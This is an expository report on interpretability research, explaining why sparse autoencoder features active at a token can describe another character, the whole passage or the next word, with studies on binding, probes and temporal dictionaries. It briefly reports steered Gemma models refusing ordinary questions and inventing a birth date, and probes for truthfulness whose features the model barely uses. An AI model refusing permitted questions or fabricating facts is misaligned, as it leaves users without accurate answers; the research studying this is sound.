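# When the sparse features active at a token do not describe that token's entity

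## What the features at one token are, and why they look like a description of it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers try to break the network's intermediate numbers into parts that a person can understand. For language models, the most common such part is the sparse feature, a pattern in those numbers that appears on a narrow range of text, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or mistakes in computer code. Tools for browsing features let a reader pick one word of a text and see which features are active there, each with a short label.

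The list of features active at a word looks like a description of whatever the word refers to, and often it is a good one. But the list at "Bob" can also include features that describe someone else in the text, or the passage as a whole, and it doesn't show whom or what each feature describes.

### One vector per token position

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a separate vector (a long list of numbers) at each token's position in the text. If each word and each period counts as one token, the text "Alice is tall. Bob is calm." has eight positions and therefore eight vectors.

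Each vector starts as a stored code for the token itself. Each of the model's layers then adds its output to the vector in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and write to it, but the stream does no computing itself. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. In large models the vector can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so it can hold many kinds of information at once.

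A layer has two parts. The second of them, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), takes the vector at one position, transforms it and adds the result at that same position, with no access to the neighbors. Everything that moves between positions moves through the first part, attention. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and at each position a head does three things:

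1. It compares the current vector with the vectors at all positions up to and including the current one, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one.
2. It multiplies each of those vectors by a learned matrix that keeps some of the contents and drops the rest.
3. It sums the results according to the weights, and a second learned matrix writes the sum into the current position's vector.

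A head adds Σ A(p,q) · W_O W_V x(q) to the vector at position p, where the sum runs over positions q no later than p, x(q) is the vector at q, and A(p,q) is the weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from (the weights A) is separate from what it copies (the matrices W_O and W_V).

Heads cannot look ahead, because the model's task is to predict the next token and access to later tokens would give away the answer. The vector at "Alice" therefore cannot reflect the word "tall", which comes later. The earliest position that can hold the fact that Alice is tall is "tall" itself, and the next is the period. At "Bob", the whole sentence about Alice is available, but nothing about Bob's character is.

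### Dictionaries, features and labels

A single number in one of these vectors usually means nothing to a person, since the model spreads each concept over many numbers and reuses each number for many concepts. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that gets around this. The idea is to approximate every activation (the vector at one position and layer) by a combination of only a few directions from a very large set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out the decomposition for language models. With an error term to make it exact, it reads:

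x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector (the bias), each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength of that direction in x, and e is the part of x that the dictionary doesn't capture. Most of the f's are zero. A feature is one direction d together with its strength f at a given position.

The usual way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network whose encoder computes the f's from x and whose decoder adds up the directions to rebuild x. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalizes the use of many features at once. A transcoder is similar but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as the most widely adopted framework of this kind, with typical dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 features.

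In the largest early test, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied dictionaries of up to 34 million features to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be in the error term, which a list of active features leaves out.

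The encoder takes as input a single vector from one position. Its equation records whether a direction is present in x and how strongly, but has no term for how the direction got there.

The directions come without names, so someone has to label them. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model example texts that marked the tokens where a feature was active, and asked it to explain the feature. They then tested the explanation by having the model use it to predict the feature's activations on new text. Variants of this procedure now produce most feature labels. Templeton and colleagues compare such a label to a "variable name" in a program. This seems about right, since a variable name is useful at a glance but doesn't replace reading the code.

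In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) re-examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two small models. The labels averaged just under three words, and about 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features across 18 layers. McCann expects machine-written labels to be at least as repetitive but did not measure them.

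The procedure also explains why a label gives a topic but not whom the topic is about. Suppose a feature is active on a tall basketball player in a sports report, a tall aunt in a novel and a tall stranger in a police statement. The labeller looks for what the excerpts have in common, which is tallness, and leaves out the person, who changes from excerpt to excerpt. The resulting label, "tall people", is accurate but doesn't identify who is tall in a given text. Sometimes a label even omits a topic, domain or tone common to all the activating texts, which Kim and colleagues classify as "Missed Context".

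### Binding, and the reading it invites

Better labels alone would not fix this, because a sum of features has no structure beyond the features themselves. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the example that adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector produces the same result whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses objects that share a feature, such as a blue bag and a blue hat, to make the point that knowing which features are present does not determine how they make up the objects. Binding is the representation of which attribute or role belongs to which entity. A model that summed "Alice", "tall", "Bob" and "calm" into one vector would lose this information, because "Alice is tall. Bob is calm." and "Alice is calm. Bob is tall." would give the same sum.

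A transformer, however, has eight vectors for this text and not one. "Tall" can sit on the tokens of Alice's sentence and "calm" on the tokens of Bob's, and position does the work of keeping them apart. There is good experimental support for part of this picture. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the model LLaMA-30B texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked where each of them lives. They replaced the activations at one country's token with activations from a different text about a different country. The model's answer for that person changed to match the new country, while its answer for the other person stayed as it was. So the information about an attribute does sit largely at the attribute's own token. (This evidence comes from swapping whole activations. No dictionary was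 involved.)

The same paper shows that position is only part of the explanation. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model ties France to Alice by adding an extra vector at both tokens, a kind of matching tag that they call a binding ID. When they swapped the two countries' tags but not the countries themselves, accuracy on the two questions fell from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03, because the model now paired each person with the other person's country. Swapping the people's tags as well brought accuracy back to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors in place of the tags had almost no effect. A feature for "France" would presumably look much the same before and after the countries' tags were swapped. Unless the dictionary also had recognizable features for the tags, a reader of the feature list would see no sign that the model now paired France with the other person.

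Still, because "Bob" has its own vector and the features are the contents of that vector, it is natural to infer that the features are attributes of Bob. In this report, the "bound reading" means interpreting the features active at a token as attributes of the entity that the token names.

Reading a token's active features as a description of the thing it names can work well. Templeton and colleagues list the five most active features on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge". One responds to the bridge itself, one to the word "bridge" in several languages, one to phrases that involve "Golden Gate", one to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one to names of landmarks like Machu Picchu. Together they describe the bridge correctly. But the word "Bridge" alone does not determine which bridge is meant, so the first and third features can only be there because attention brought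 information over from "Golden" and "Gate".

### What else is in the vector

A token's vector also holds information that attention has brought in from other positions, and information that later layers will use to predict the next word. So we can't infer, as the bound reading requires, that a vector's contents are about Bob just because the vector belongs to Bob's token.

Elhage and colleagues avoid the older term "embedding" because it suggests a code for one word. Because of attention, they believe, the residual stream often devotes part of its space to tokens other than the present one. Wattenberg and Viégas describe how this could mislead someone reading a list of features. Suppose attention adds a transformed copy of an earlier vector y to the current vector x, giving x + Ay, where the matrix A moves the copied content into its own directions so that later layers can tell it apart from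 x. A dictionary trained on such sums would tend to learn two directions for tallness, one for "tall" in x and an "echo" for "tall" in Ay. Both would be active on texts about tall people, and a labeller could easily call both "tall".

That argument was theoretical and left open whether real networks behave this way. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) have since used classifiers on a model's activations to show that the tokens about one character also carry the previous character's traits, in largely separate directions. They did not use a dictionary, so the echo features remain a conjecture.

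The last step of a transformer turns the final vector at each position into scores for every possible next token. So the vector at "Bob" has to end up as a guess about the word after "Bob", whatever it held earlier.

Imagine, then, a longer story in which a feature with the label "tall" is active at some later mention of "Bob". At least four accounts fit:

- Bob is tall, and the text has already established it.
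- Alice is tall, and attention has copied her height to Bob's token.
- The passage is about height, or the person now speaking has brought it up, and the feature would be active at almost any word here.
- "Tall" or a related word is likely to come next, whoever it turns out to describe.

Features of the last two sorts are fairly common. In one of the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose. "The" names no entity, so the bound reading does not apply. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports features in Gemma 2 2B that stay active over long stretches of text and seem to follow the text's current main idea, with a different idea in each text. It also reports features whose main effect is to raise the scores of words with a given first letter.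 A DNA feature in the study by Bricken and colleagues is active on the characters 5'-, which are not DNA but usually come just before it. Some features are even labelled by what they predict, such as the 14 in McCann's sample with the label "predicts plural verbs".

The distinction matters most when the entity is the model itself. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and found active features for destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. They warned against concluding that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. They noted that a feature for harmful AI may be active because the model is explaining that its training was meant to make it harmless.

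### Probes, averaged directions, steering and ablation

Much of the evidence on what a token's vector holds comes from methods that need no dictionary, such as linear probes and averaged directions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations, such as "the person under discussion is tall". To compute an averaged direction, they average the activations over texts that have a property and subtract a baseline, usually the average over texts that lack it.

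Two further methods test whether a direction affects the model's output. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, or holds a feature at a chosen strength. Ablation removes the direction or sets the feature to zero. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Their ablations show that the most strongly active features can differ from those that most affect the model's answer. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Of the ten features most strongly active across the sentence, only three were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, ranked 70th by activation but was among the five whose removal had the largest effect.

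A linear probe can also recover information that a sparse autoencoder does not separate into individual features. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports on a two-layer model trained to answer questions about texts like "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." A linear probe recovered the model's internal address for each fact, the combination of person and relation, with 100% accuracy, and altering that address changed the model's answers. A sparse autoencoder trained at the same place reconstructed the activations well enough to preserve the model's performance but did not recover the address as clean individual features. A list of the active features would therefore have had no clear entry for what linked Alice to Paris. The model is tiny, however, and its texts are artificial.

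## The token's own entity or another one

For some features, the bound reading, which assigns a feature to the token's own entity, is reliable. But a token in one character's description can also carry the previous character's traits. If Alice is described just before Bob and a feature for her height is active at a token in Bob's description, the bound reading wrongly assigns Alice's height to Bob.

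### Features that describe the token's own entity

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) searched for dictionary features that show whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing just named. They took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, complete sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. They discarded the entities in between.

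They then applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

separation = (share of known entities with the feature active) − (share of unknown entities with the feature active)

For features that respond to unknown entities, the sign is reversed. The ranking used each feature's worst score across the four entity types, because a feature that responded only to famous movies would score well on movies and badly on songs. Features active on more than 2% of random tokens were excluded. The best features were in the middle layers.

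The top pair of features in Gemma 2 2B distinguishes known entities from unknown ones with similar names. The known-entity feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Song titles released after the models' training data ended activated the unknown-entity features more often and the known-entity features less often.

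The bound reading works here, as it did for "Bridge", because the feature at "Men" describes the movie whose title ends there, even though the two titles differ only in "12" and "20". Ferrando and colleagues found early attention heads that merge the parts of a name into its last token. So the bound reading is compatible with information from other positions, as long as those positions belong to the same entity.

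The same study also has a case where the bound reading makes no sense. At the word "model" in the marker that opens the model's turn, one feature tends to be more active before a wrong answer than before a right one (this holds for about 73% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer). In ordinary text the feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain facts, so it isn't describing the word "model" here.

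To test whether the entity features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it answered questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every question. It even refused to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly rarer, and in one example the model gave a made-up birth date for a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream sharply reduced refusals. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

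They also found a plausible mechanism for the effect. Some later attention heads copy an entity's attributes from its last token to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced that attention even for known entities.

The steering was very strong, though, with an added vector about twice as long as the whole residual-stream vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two features at strengths that occur on ordinary text. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown entities on new names, and that the original steering works, raising the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But setting the unknown-entity feature near the top of its natural range, at the name's last token, raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, within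 the margin of error. A value beyond anything in unedited text raised it by 12 points.

Another of their tests pairs a question about a known entity with a similar question about an unknown one. They copied the feature's value from the unknown case into the known case and computed how much of the natural difference in behavior came with it:

ρ = (refusal rate on known entities with the copied value − refusal rate on known entities) / (refusal rate on unknown entities − refusal rate on known entities)

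ρ would be 1 if the feature's value were enough to reproduce the whole difference. It was 0.12 for the unknown-entity feature and 0.05 for the known-entity feature. Copying in the opposite direction, from known to unknown, removed 0.07 and 0.20 of the difference. None of the four effects differed clearly from zero.

A test with abbreviations shows that the information missing from the known-entity feature is elsewhere in the same token's vector. The model answers more accurately about the game Battlefield Play4Free when the question uses the full name instead of "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire vector at the common name's last token into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered none.

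So these features describe the entity well, but at normal strength and at a single token they seem to account for little of what the model does. Removing the unknown-entity direction everywhere has a large effect, which may still be consistent with this. In a control experiment with a separate refusal direction, Che and Li found that zeroing it at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at all layers and positions lowered them by 45.

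Showing that information is present in a vector therefore takes separate evidence from showing that the model uses it. Information is present if someone can read it out of the vector, and the model uses it if the output depends on it.

### How Alice's height could reach Bob's tokens

Attention can also move information from one character to the next. In the additive model of Wattenberg and Viégas, it adds a transformed copy of the earlier vector to the current one:

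t′ = t + A·t_prev

In the paper's example, t_prev is the vector at the token directly before. Attention can also reach further back, so with two characters, t_prev could be the vector at the end of Alice's sentence and t the vector at the end of Bob's.

Suppose that vectors have four numbers, "tall" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "calm" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose also that A is a rotation that swaps the first two numbers with the last two, so that it turns "tall" into (0, 0, 1, 0). For "Alice is tall. Bob is calm.", the vector at the end of Bob's sentence is then

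t′ = (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

For "Alice is calm. Bob is tall.", it is

t′ = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

The two texts now give different vectors. Bob's height is in the first number and Alice's is in the third, so a later layer can read either one without mixing them up. Wattenberg and Viégas say each such matrix defines a "slot" where the network can write data and find it again.

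A dictionary trained on many vectors of this kind would learn four directions for the two traits. With m concepts it would learn 2m features, or 3m if the vector also held the character before Alice. The direction (0, 0, 1, 0) represents "tall" for the previous character, so it is active on Bob's tokens because Alice is tall. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that automatic labelling relies on the text right around the tokens where a feature is most active, which suits features about the current subject but may mislabel features about an earlier one.

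Now let A be the identity matrix, which copies a vector unchanged. Both texts give (1, 1, 0, 0). The only "tall" feature is active in both cases, so the vector does not show who is tall.

A real matrix could fall anywhere between these cases. If A rotated "tall" only partway, to (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), the vector at the end of calm Bob's sentence would be (0.6, 1, 0.8, 0). Its component along the ordinary "tall" direction would be 0.6, and someone reading the features might conclude that Bob is fairly tall.

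Small transformers can also learn to keep order without rotation. *Order by Scale* describes a toy attention-only model that adds the vectors with unequal weights. If A halved everything, the vector would be (0.5, 1, 0, 0) when Alice is tall and (1, 0.5, 0, 0) when Bob is. The same two features are active in both cases, and only their relative strength differs. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found that autoencoders learn features whose strength tracks the order in the toy model, so a list showing only which features are active would omit the order.

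The additive model is both a conjecture and a simplification. Wattenberg and Viégas noted that a real attention head copies only part of a vector, that the formula ignores a transformer's nonlinear steps, and that the matrix need not be far from the identity.

### Two characters at one position

In April 2026 Bogdan and Lindsey tested the idea on Qwen3-32B, an open large language model, using linear probes. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters. Each character has one of 15 traits, which the description suggests through behavior, such as going over conversations hours after they end. The researchers recorded the activations at layer 45 at four periods in each description, for a total of 32 positions per prompt.

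An ordinary probe assigns one trait to each vector. That won't do if the vector holds the traits of several characters. So Bogdan and Lindsey trained several linear classifiers together, which they call slots, along with a routing rule that determines how much each slot counts for a given position and character. In outline:

prediction(t, e) = Σₖ πₖ(t, e) · slotₖ(h(t))

Here h(t) is the vector at position t, slotₖ is the k-th classifier, and πₖ(t, e) is the weight on that classifier when predicting a trait of character e. The researchers let training determine which slot serves which character, based on which division best predicted the traits, instead of fixing it in advance.

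The main division was between the current character and the one just before it. The probe was most accurate for the current character and still did well on the previous one. Its accuracy dropped steeply for characters further back, except for the first character in the list, which stayed readable throughout.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
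| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

These are averages over all characters and positions, including the distant characters that the probe mostly gets wrong. Random guessing among 15 traits would be right about 7% of the time. The second slot brings by far the largest gain in all three models.

The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots are almost unrelated, with a correlation of just 0.11. In the terms of the additive model, A looks much more like a rotation into new directions than like the identity. (This doesn't mean that one clean rotation does the copying for every trait, and the actual mechanism could be messier.)

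Because every slot uses the same weights at all positions, the pattern could be an artifact of the method. Bogdan and Lindsey checked this by training a separate probe for each combination of position and character. Average accuracy fell to 50.3% because each probe had less training data, but the pattern was broadly the same. Accuracy was high for the current character, lower for the previous one, and poor for most others.

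In conversations where the user and the assistant take turns describing characters, the current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again. Qwen3-32B also had a slot for characters that the same speaker had described earlier, but such extra slots varied between models. When the user or the assistant described themselves, the model represented their traits much like anyone else's. Emotions in dialogue similarly have separate directions for the current speaker and the other speaker.

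### What the model does with the copy

A probe can thus read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens. To test whether the model uses that information there, Bogdan and Lindsey edited the activations during several tasks. The prompts were plain lists that began "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and continued with Carol (funny), David (brave) and Elaine (organized).

One task was to name the character who came after Alice, which is Bob. The researchers made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David comes after Alice, and copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from it into the first list. Those two sentences have the same words in both lists, and only the character before each one differs. The model's score for "David" rose relative to "Bob", so the model does use information about the previous character for this question. Replacing the key vectors, which determine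 where attention reads from, had a larger effect than replacing the value vectors, which determine what it copies. This would make sense if the model finds the answer by attending to a position marked "the previous character is Alice".

A second task was to report whether any two neighbors in the list have opposite traits. Here Bogdan and Lindsey used averaged directions. They took the activations at the trait words of 1,000 lists and defined, for each trait x:

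v_prior(x) = average activation at a character's trait word, over all cases where the previous character has trait x

At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence they then added

Δ = 0.1 · (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall))

The edit removes the information that the character before Bob is tall and adds the information that the character is uncool. The text stays the same and contains no conflict, but the edit made the model more likely to answer that there was a conflict, and the reverse edit made it less likely. The edits had this effect only when applied to the input of the MLP layers, not to the key and value vectors, so the comparison between neighbors probably happens in the MLPs at Bob's own tokens.

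The evidence for this second task is somewhat weaker than for the first. Steering much harder seemed to destroy Bob's own trait, and the model's output then listed it as unknown. When the researchers steered Alice's trait on her own tokens for comparison, both the edit and its reverse pushed the answer toward "yes", which suggests that the effect came partly from damage to the model.

Simple factual questions gave a very different result. To test how the model answers whether anyone in the list is tall, Bogdan and Lindsey took activations from a list in which Alice is tall and put them into a list in which she is funny. Replacing the activations at Alice's tokens moved the answer toward "yes", but replacing those at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, although a probe could have read there that the previous character was tall. Similarly, when the model had to complete "The tall character is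 named", editing the tokens of Alice and Carol, who had traded traits, changed the name, while editing the tokens of the characters after them did not.

The model therefore has Alice's height in two places, but it reads only from her own tokens when answering a direct question about her height. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that replacing the activations at a country's own token changes where the model places a person. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked at texts in which the state of things changes. The models they studied retrieved and combined the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than keeping an up-to-date record as the text went on.

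The model uses the copy on Bob's tokens to work out who follows whom and whether neighbors clash, but apparently not to work out who is tall. If a dictionary contains an echo feature for tallness, its activation at Bob's token describes Alice and matters for only some questions. A steering test on a single task could easily miss this.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested whether one token can hold two complete facts. They gave various models sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." To process these in order, a model has to tie both "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" to the single word "food". The model then had to complete a sentence like "Alice is the one who consumes" with the right object.

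This is easy for a human reader. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, often got it wrong. A model could score 75% by storing one of the two facts for each object and guessing the other, so scores up to that level are not impressive. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were frontier models in late 2025, succeeded most consistently.

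Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better when the object came before the two names, so that each name's token could hold its own fact. The difficulty therefore seems to come from having to store two facts at one position.

This test looked only at the models' answers, so it is unclear how the frontier models manage. They might have a separate direction for each pairing of person and verb, or they might move one of the facts to a neighboring token, such as the period. None of the models was allowed to write out its reasoning before answering. If they were, many would probably restate the sentence as two simple ones, which would remove the difficulty.

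### From probes to dictionary features

None of the evidence for the two slots comes from a dictionary of sparse features, and there are several ways a result about probes can fail to hold for features.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a probe that accurately predicts a property may be detecting something that merely correlates with it, and that later layers may never use the property even if it is there. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small models that process sequences of brackets. Probes could read three quantities from the activations: how deeply nested a bracket is, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the "top of the stack", which is the open bracket that has to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost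 no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top of the stack ruined it. These are different kinds of intervention, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but it suggests that the models made little use of depth and distance even though probes could read them.

The additive model may explain why a probe might learn the wrong direction. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a probe for toxic content that learns only from the last token of each prompt. If this token is usually a harmless function word and the toxic word comes just before it, the probe will learn the echo direction A·v, where v is the direction for toxicity in the current token. The probe may detect toxicity well, but if the model's next word depends mainly on v, removing A·v won't make the output much less toxic.

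Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured a gap of this kind with actual dictionary features. They took a probe for truthfulness and applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under instructions to answer wrongly. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways, by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to it. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. (Chance would give less than one.)

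Removing features that were on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped it on 6%, and removing random features flipped it on 1%. A researcher who picks dictionary features by comparing them with a probe will therefore mostly find features that the model's answer doesn't depend on much.

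A dictionary may also have no single feature for what a probe reads, as with the person-and-relation addresses in the toy model of *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*. *Investigating Relational Composition*, which appears to describe the same experiments, gives an F1 score for the single feature that best identified each address. The score is 1 if the feature is active in all the right cases and no others. In the residual stream, the average was 0.195 for addresses, compared with 0.958 for the answers stored at the same position, such as "Paris" in "Alice lives in Paris".

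The attribute has a clean feature but the information about whose attribute it is does not, which is rather discouraging for the bound reading. A dictionary for a large model might do better.

For Qwen3-32B, the probe results make it plausible that a dictionary would contain echo features, but they don't establish it. The previous character's tallness could have its own feature, or it could be spread over several features that look unrelated. One way to check, proposed by Wattenberg and Viégas, is to look for a single linear transformation that pairs up many seemingly redundant features. The weights of the two slots would be a good place to start, since for each trait they give one direction for the current character and another for the previous one.

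## The surrounding passage and the current speaker

Some features describe a whole passage rather than a single entity. They can indicate that the passage is in French, about taxes, or angry in tone. Such a feature can be active at "Bob" without being about Bob in particular. In a conversation, the passage is often one speaker's turn, so a feature active at "Bob" may describe the person talking about him.

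### Features that follow the topic

Sun and colleagues use the name "context-binding latents" ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature) for the features in Gemma 2 2B that seem to follow a text's current main idea. They belong to a larger group of features that are each active on more than 10% of tokens, which is a lot for a dictionary that is supposed to be sparse. Many features in this group come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two features to represent both directions along one line.

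One pair of features is in layer 12, near the middle of the model. In one text, one feature was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features were active on healthcare and on a press conference. Within a text, the active feature often switched when the topic changed. The direction might therefore work like a register, a fixed place where the model records which of the text's topics is current. Its meaning would then depend on the text.

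To test this, Sun and colleagues gave the model web texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature of a pair had been active. The model then continued each text three times, once normally and once steered toward each feature. To steer it, they removed both features' directions from the activations and added the chosen one back at twice its strength in that text. Another language model judged whether each continuation was more like the first feature's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

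For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation toward the intended topic. With one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in the judge's verdict went in the intended direction. But this worked only when the judge saw phrases from the same text. When the phrases came from other texts, the share of "unclear" verdicts for the casino pair rose from 0.043 to 0.711. For the other ten pairs compared, it rose from at most 0.051 to at least 0.531. Feature labels usually come from examples in many texts, so a label for one of these features would be a poor guide to its effect in any particular text.

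Sun and colleagues discuss another possible explanation, which is that the features may have a fixed meaning that is very abstract and hard to put into words. When a language model explained one feature of the casino pair from examples in a single text, it gave specific answers, such as a particular series of novels. Its answers were vaguer when the examples came from different texts, such as lists of related items. Some of this difference would appear with any feature, because examples from one text have a lot in common anyway.

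The jump in "unclear" verdicts doesn't show which explanation is right, since a judge would also struggle to match a very abstract property across texts. The steering results somewhat favor the register, because adding the direction brought up the text's own topics, but Sun and colleagues say it is difficult to rule out the abstract property. Either way, the feature doesn't give someone reading the features at "Bob" a fixed attribute of Bob, and they have to get its content from the particular text.

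### How sparsity can make a passage-wide feature look local

A feature that is active at half of all tokens is easy to recognize as not describing any single token. Dictionary learning can also produce a feature that represents a property of the whole passage but is active at only a few scattered words, which makes it harder to recognize.

In the classic version of a sparse autoencoder, the penalty that keeps the features sparse grows with each feature's strength and applies separately at every token position. Suppose that a passage is in French, that the model's vector at some position contains the "French" direction with strength a, and that this direction doesn't overlap with any other active one. The best strength f for the feature is the value that minimizes

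(a − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is f = a − λ/2 if that is positive, and zero otherwise. So with λ = 1, the feature is active only where a is above 0.5.

If a is 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.45 at four consecutive words, f will be 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0. All four words are in a French passage, but the feature is active at only two of them. If one of those two is "Bob", a reader might well think that the feature is related to Bob.

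Real encoders only approximate this solution. Many newer dictionaries drop the penalty and instead keep a limited number of the strongest features. This can have a similar effect, because the "French" feature disappears wherever enough other features are stronger.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, describe the underlying problem in statistical terms. Adding up a separate penalty for each position amounts to assuming that the features at one position are independent of those at all others, and that a text needs about as many features at its start as at its end.

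Neither assumption fits the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector, and the vectors become more complex as the text goes on. So most of what is in the vector at "Bob" may also be in the vectors before it.

Lubana and colleagues also split the activations over a story into a part that changes slowly from token to token and a part that changes fast, then measured how closely the features of different dictionaries matched each part. Standard dictionaries matched the fast part better, with a similarity score of 0.54, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part.

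Their own dictionary first predicts as much of the current vector as it can from earlier tokens, then sparsely encodes the remainder. The predictable component scored 0.75 on the slow part and 0.18 on the fast part, and the remainder's scores were almost exactly reversed. This would be useful for reading features at a token because it separates what the context already contained from what is new. However, the sparsity constraint applies only to the remainder, so the predictable component may not reduce to a short list of features.

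### Dictionaries for longer stretches of text

Other researchers have kept the standard design and changed what the features have to do during training. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, still compute features for each token, but they reserve a fifth of the dictionary for features that should stay stable from one token to the next. In outline, the training objective for these features has an extra term:

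−log [ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ, zⱼ)) ]

Here zₜ is the list of the reserved features' strengths at the current token, zₜ₋₁ is the same list at the token before, and s measures how similar two lists are. The sum runs over zₜ₋₁ and the corresponding lists from other texts. The term is small when neighboring tokens have similar reserved features and tokens from different texts do not. (Without the comparison to other texts, the features could satisfy the objective by never changing at all.)

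Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active features changed clearly at the borders between passages, but some stayed active in later, unrelated passages, which may mean that the model retains information about the earlier text. A feature active at a word in the mathematics question could therefore describe Darwin's letter.

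The new term seems to matter. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with a plain penalty on differences between neighboring tokens, probes on the features became 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying a question's subject and 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from. With the term, the dictionary reconstructed single tokens in Gemma 2 2B about as well as comparable dictionaries did. Stronger versions have a clearer drawback. When each token was compared with a random earlier one instead of its direct neighbor, probes became 11 points more accurate at identifying which question a token came from but 10 points less accurate at identifying its part of speech.

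Two further approaches do not rely on individual tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson trained a dictionary on the average of all the vectors in a conversation turn. Averaging largely cancels out details that vary from word to word and preserves properties of the whole turn.

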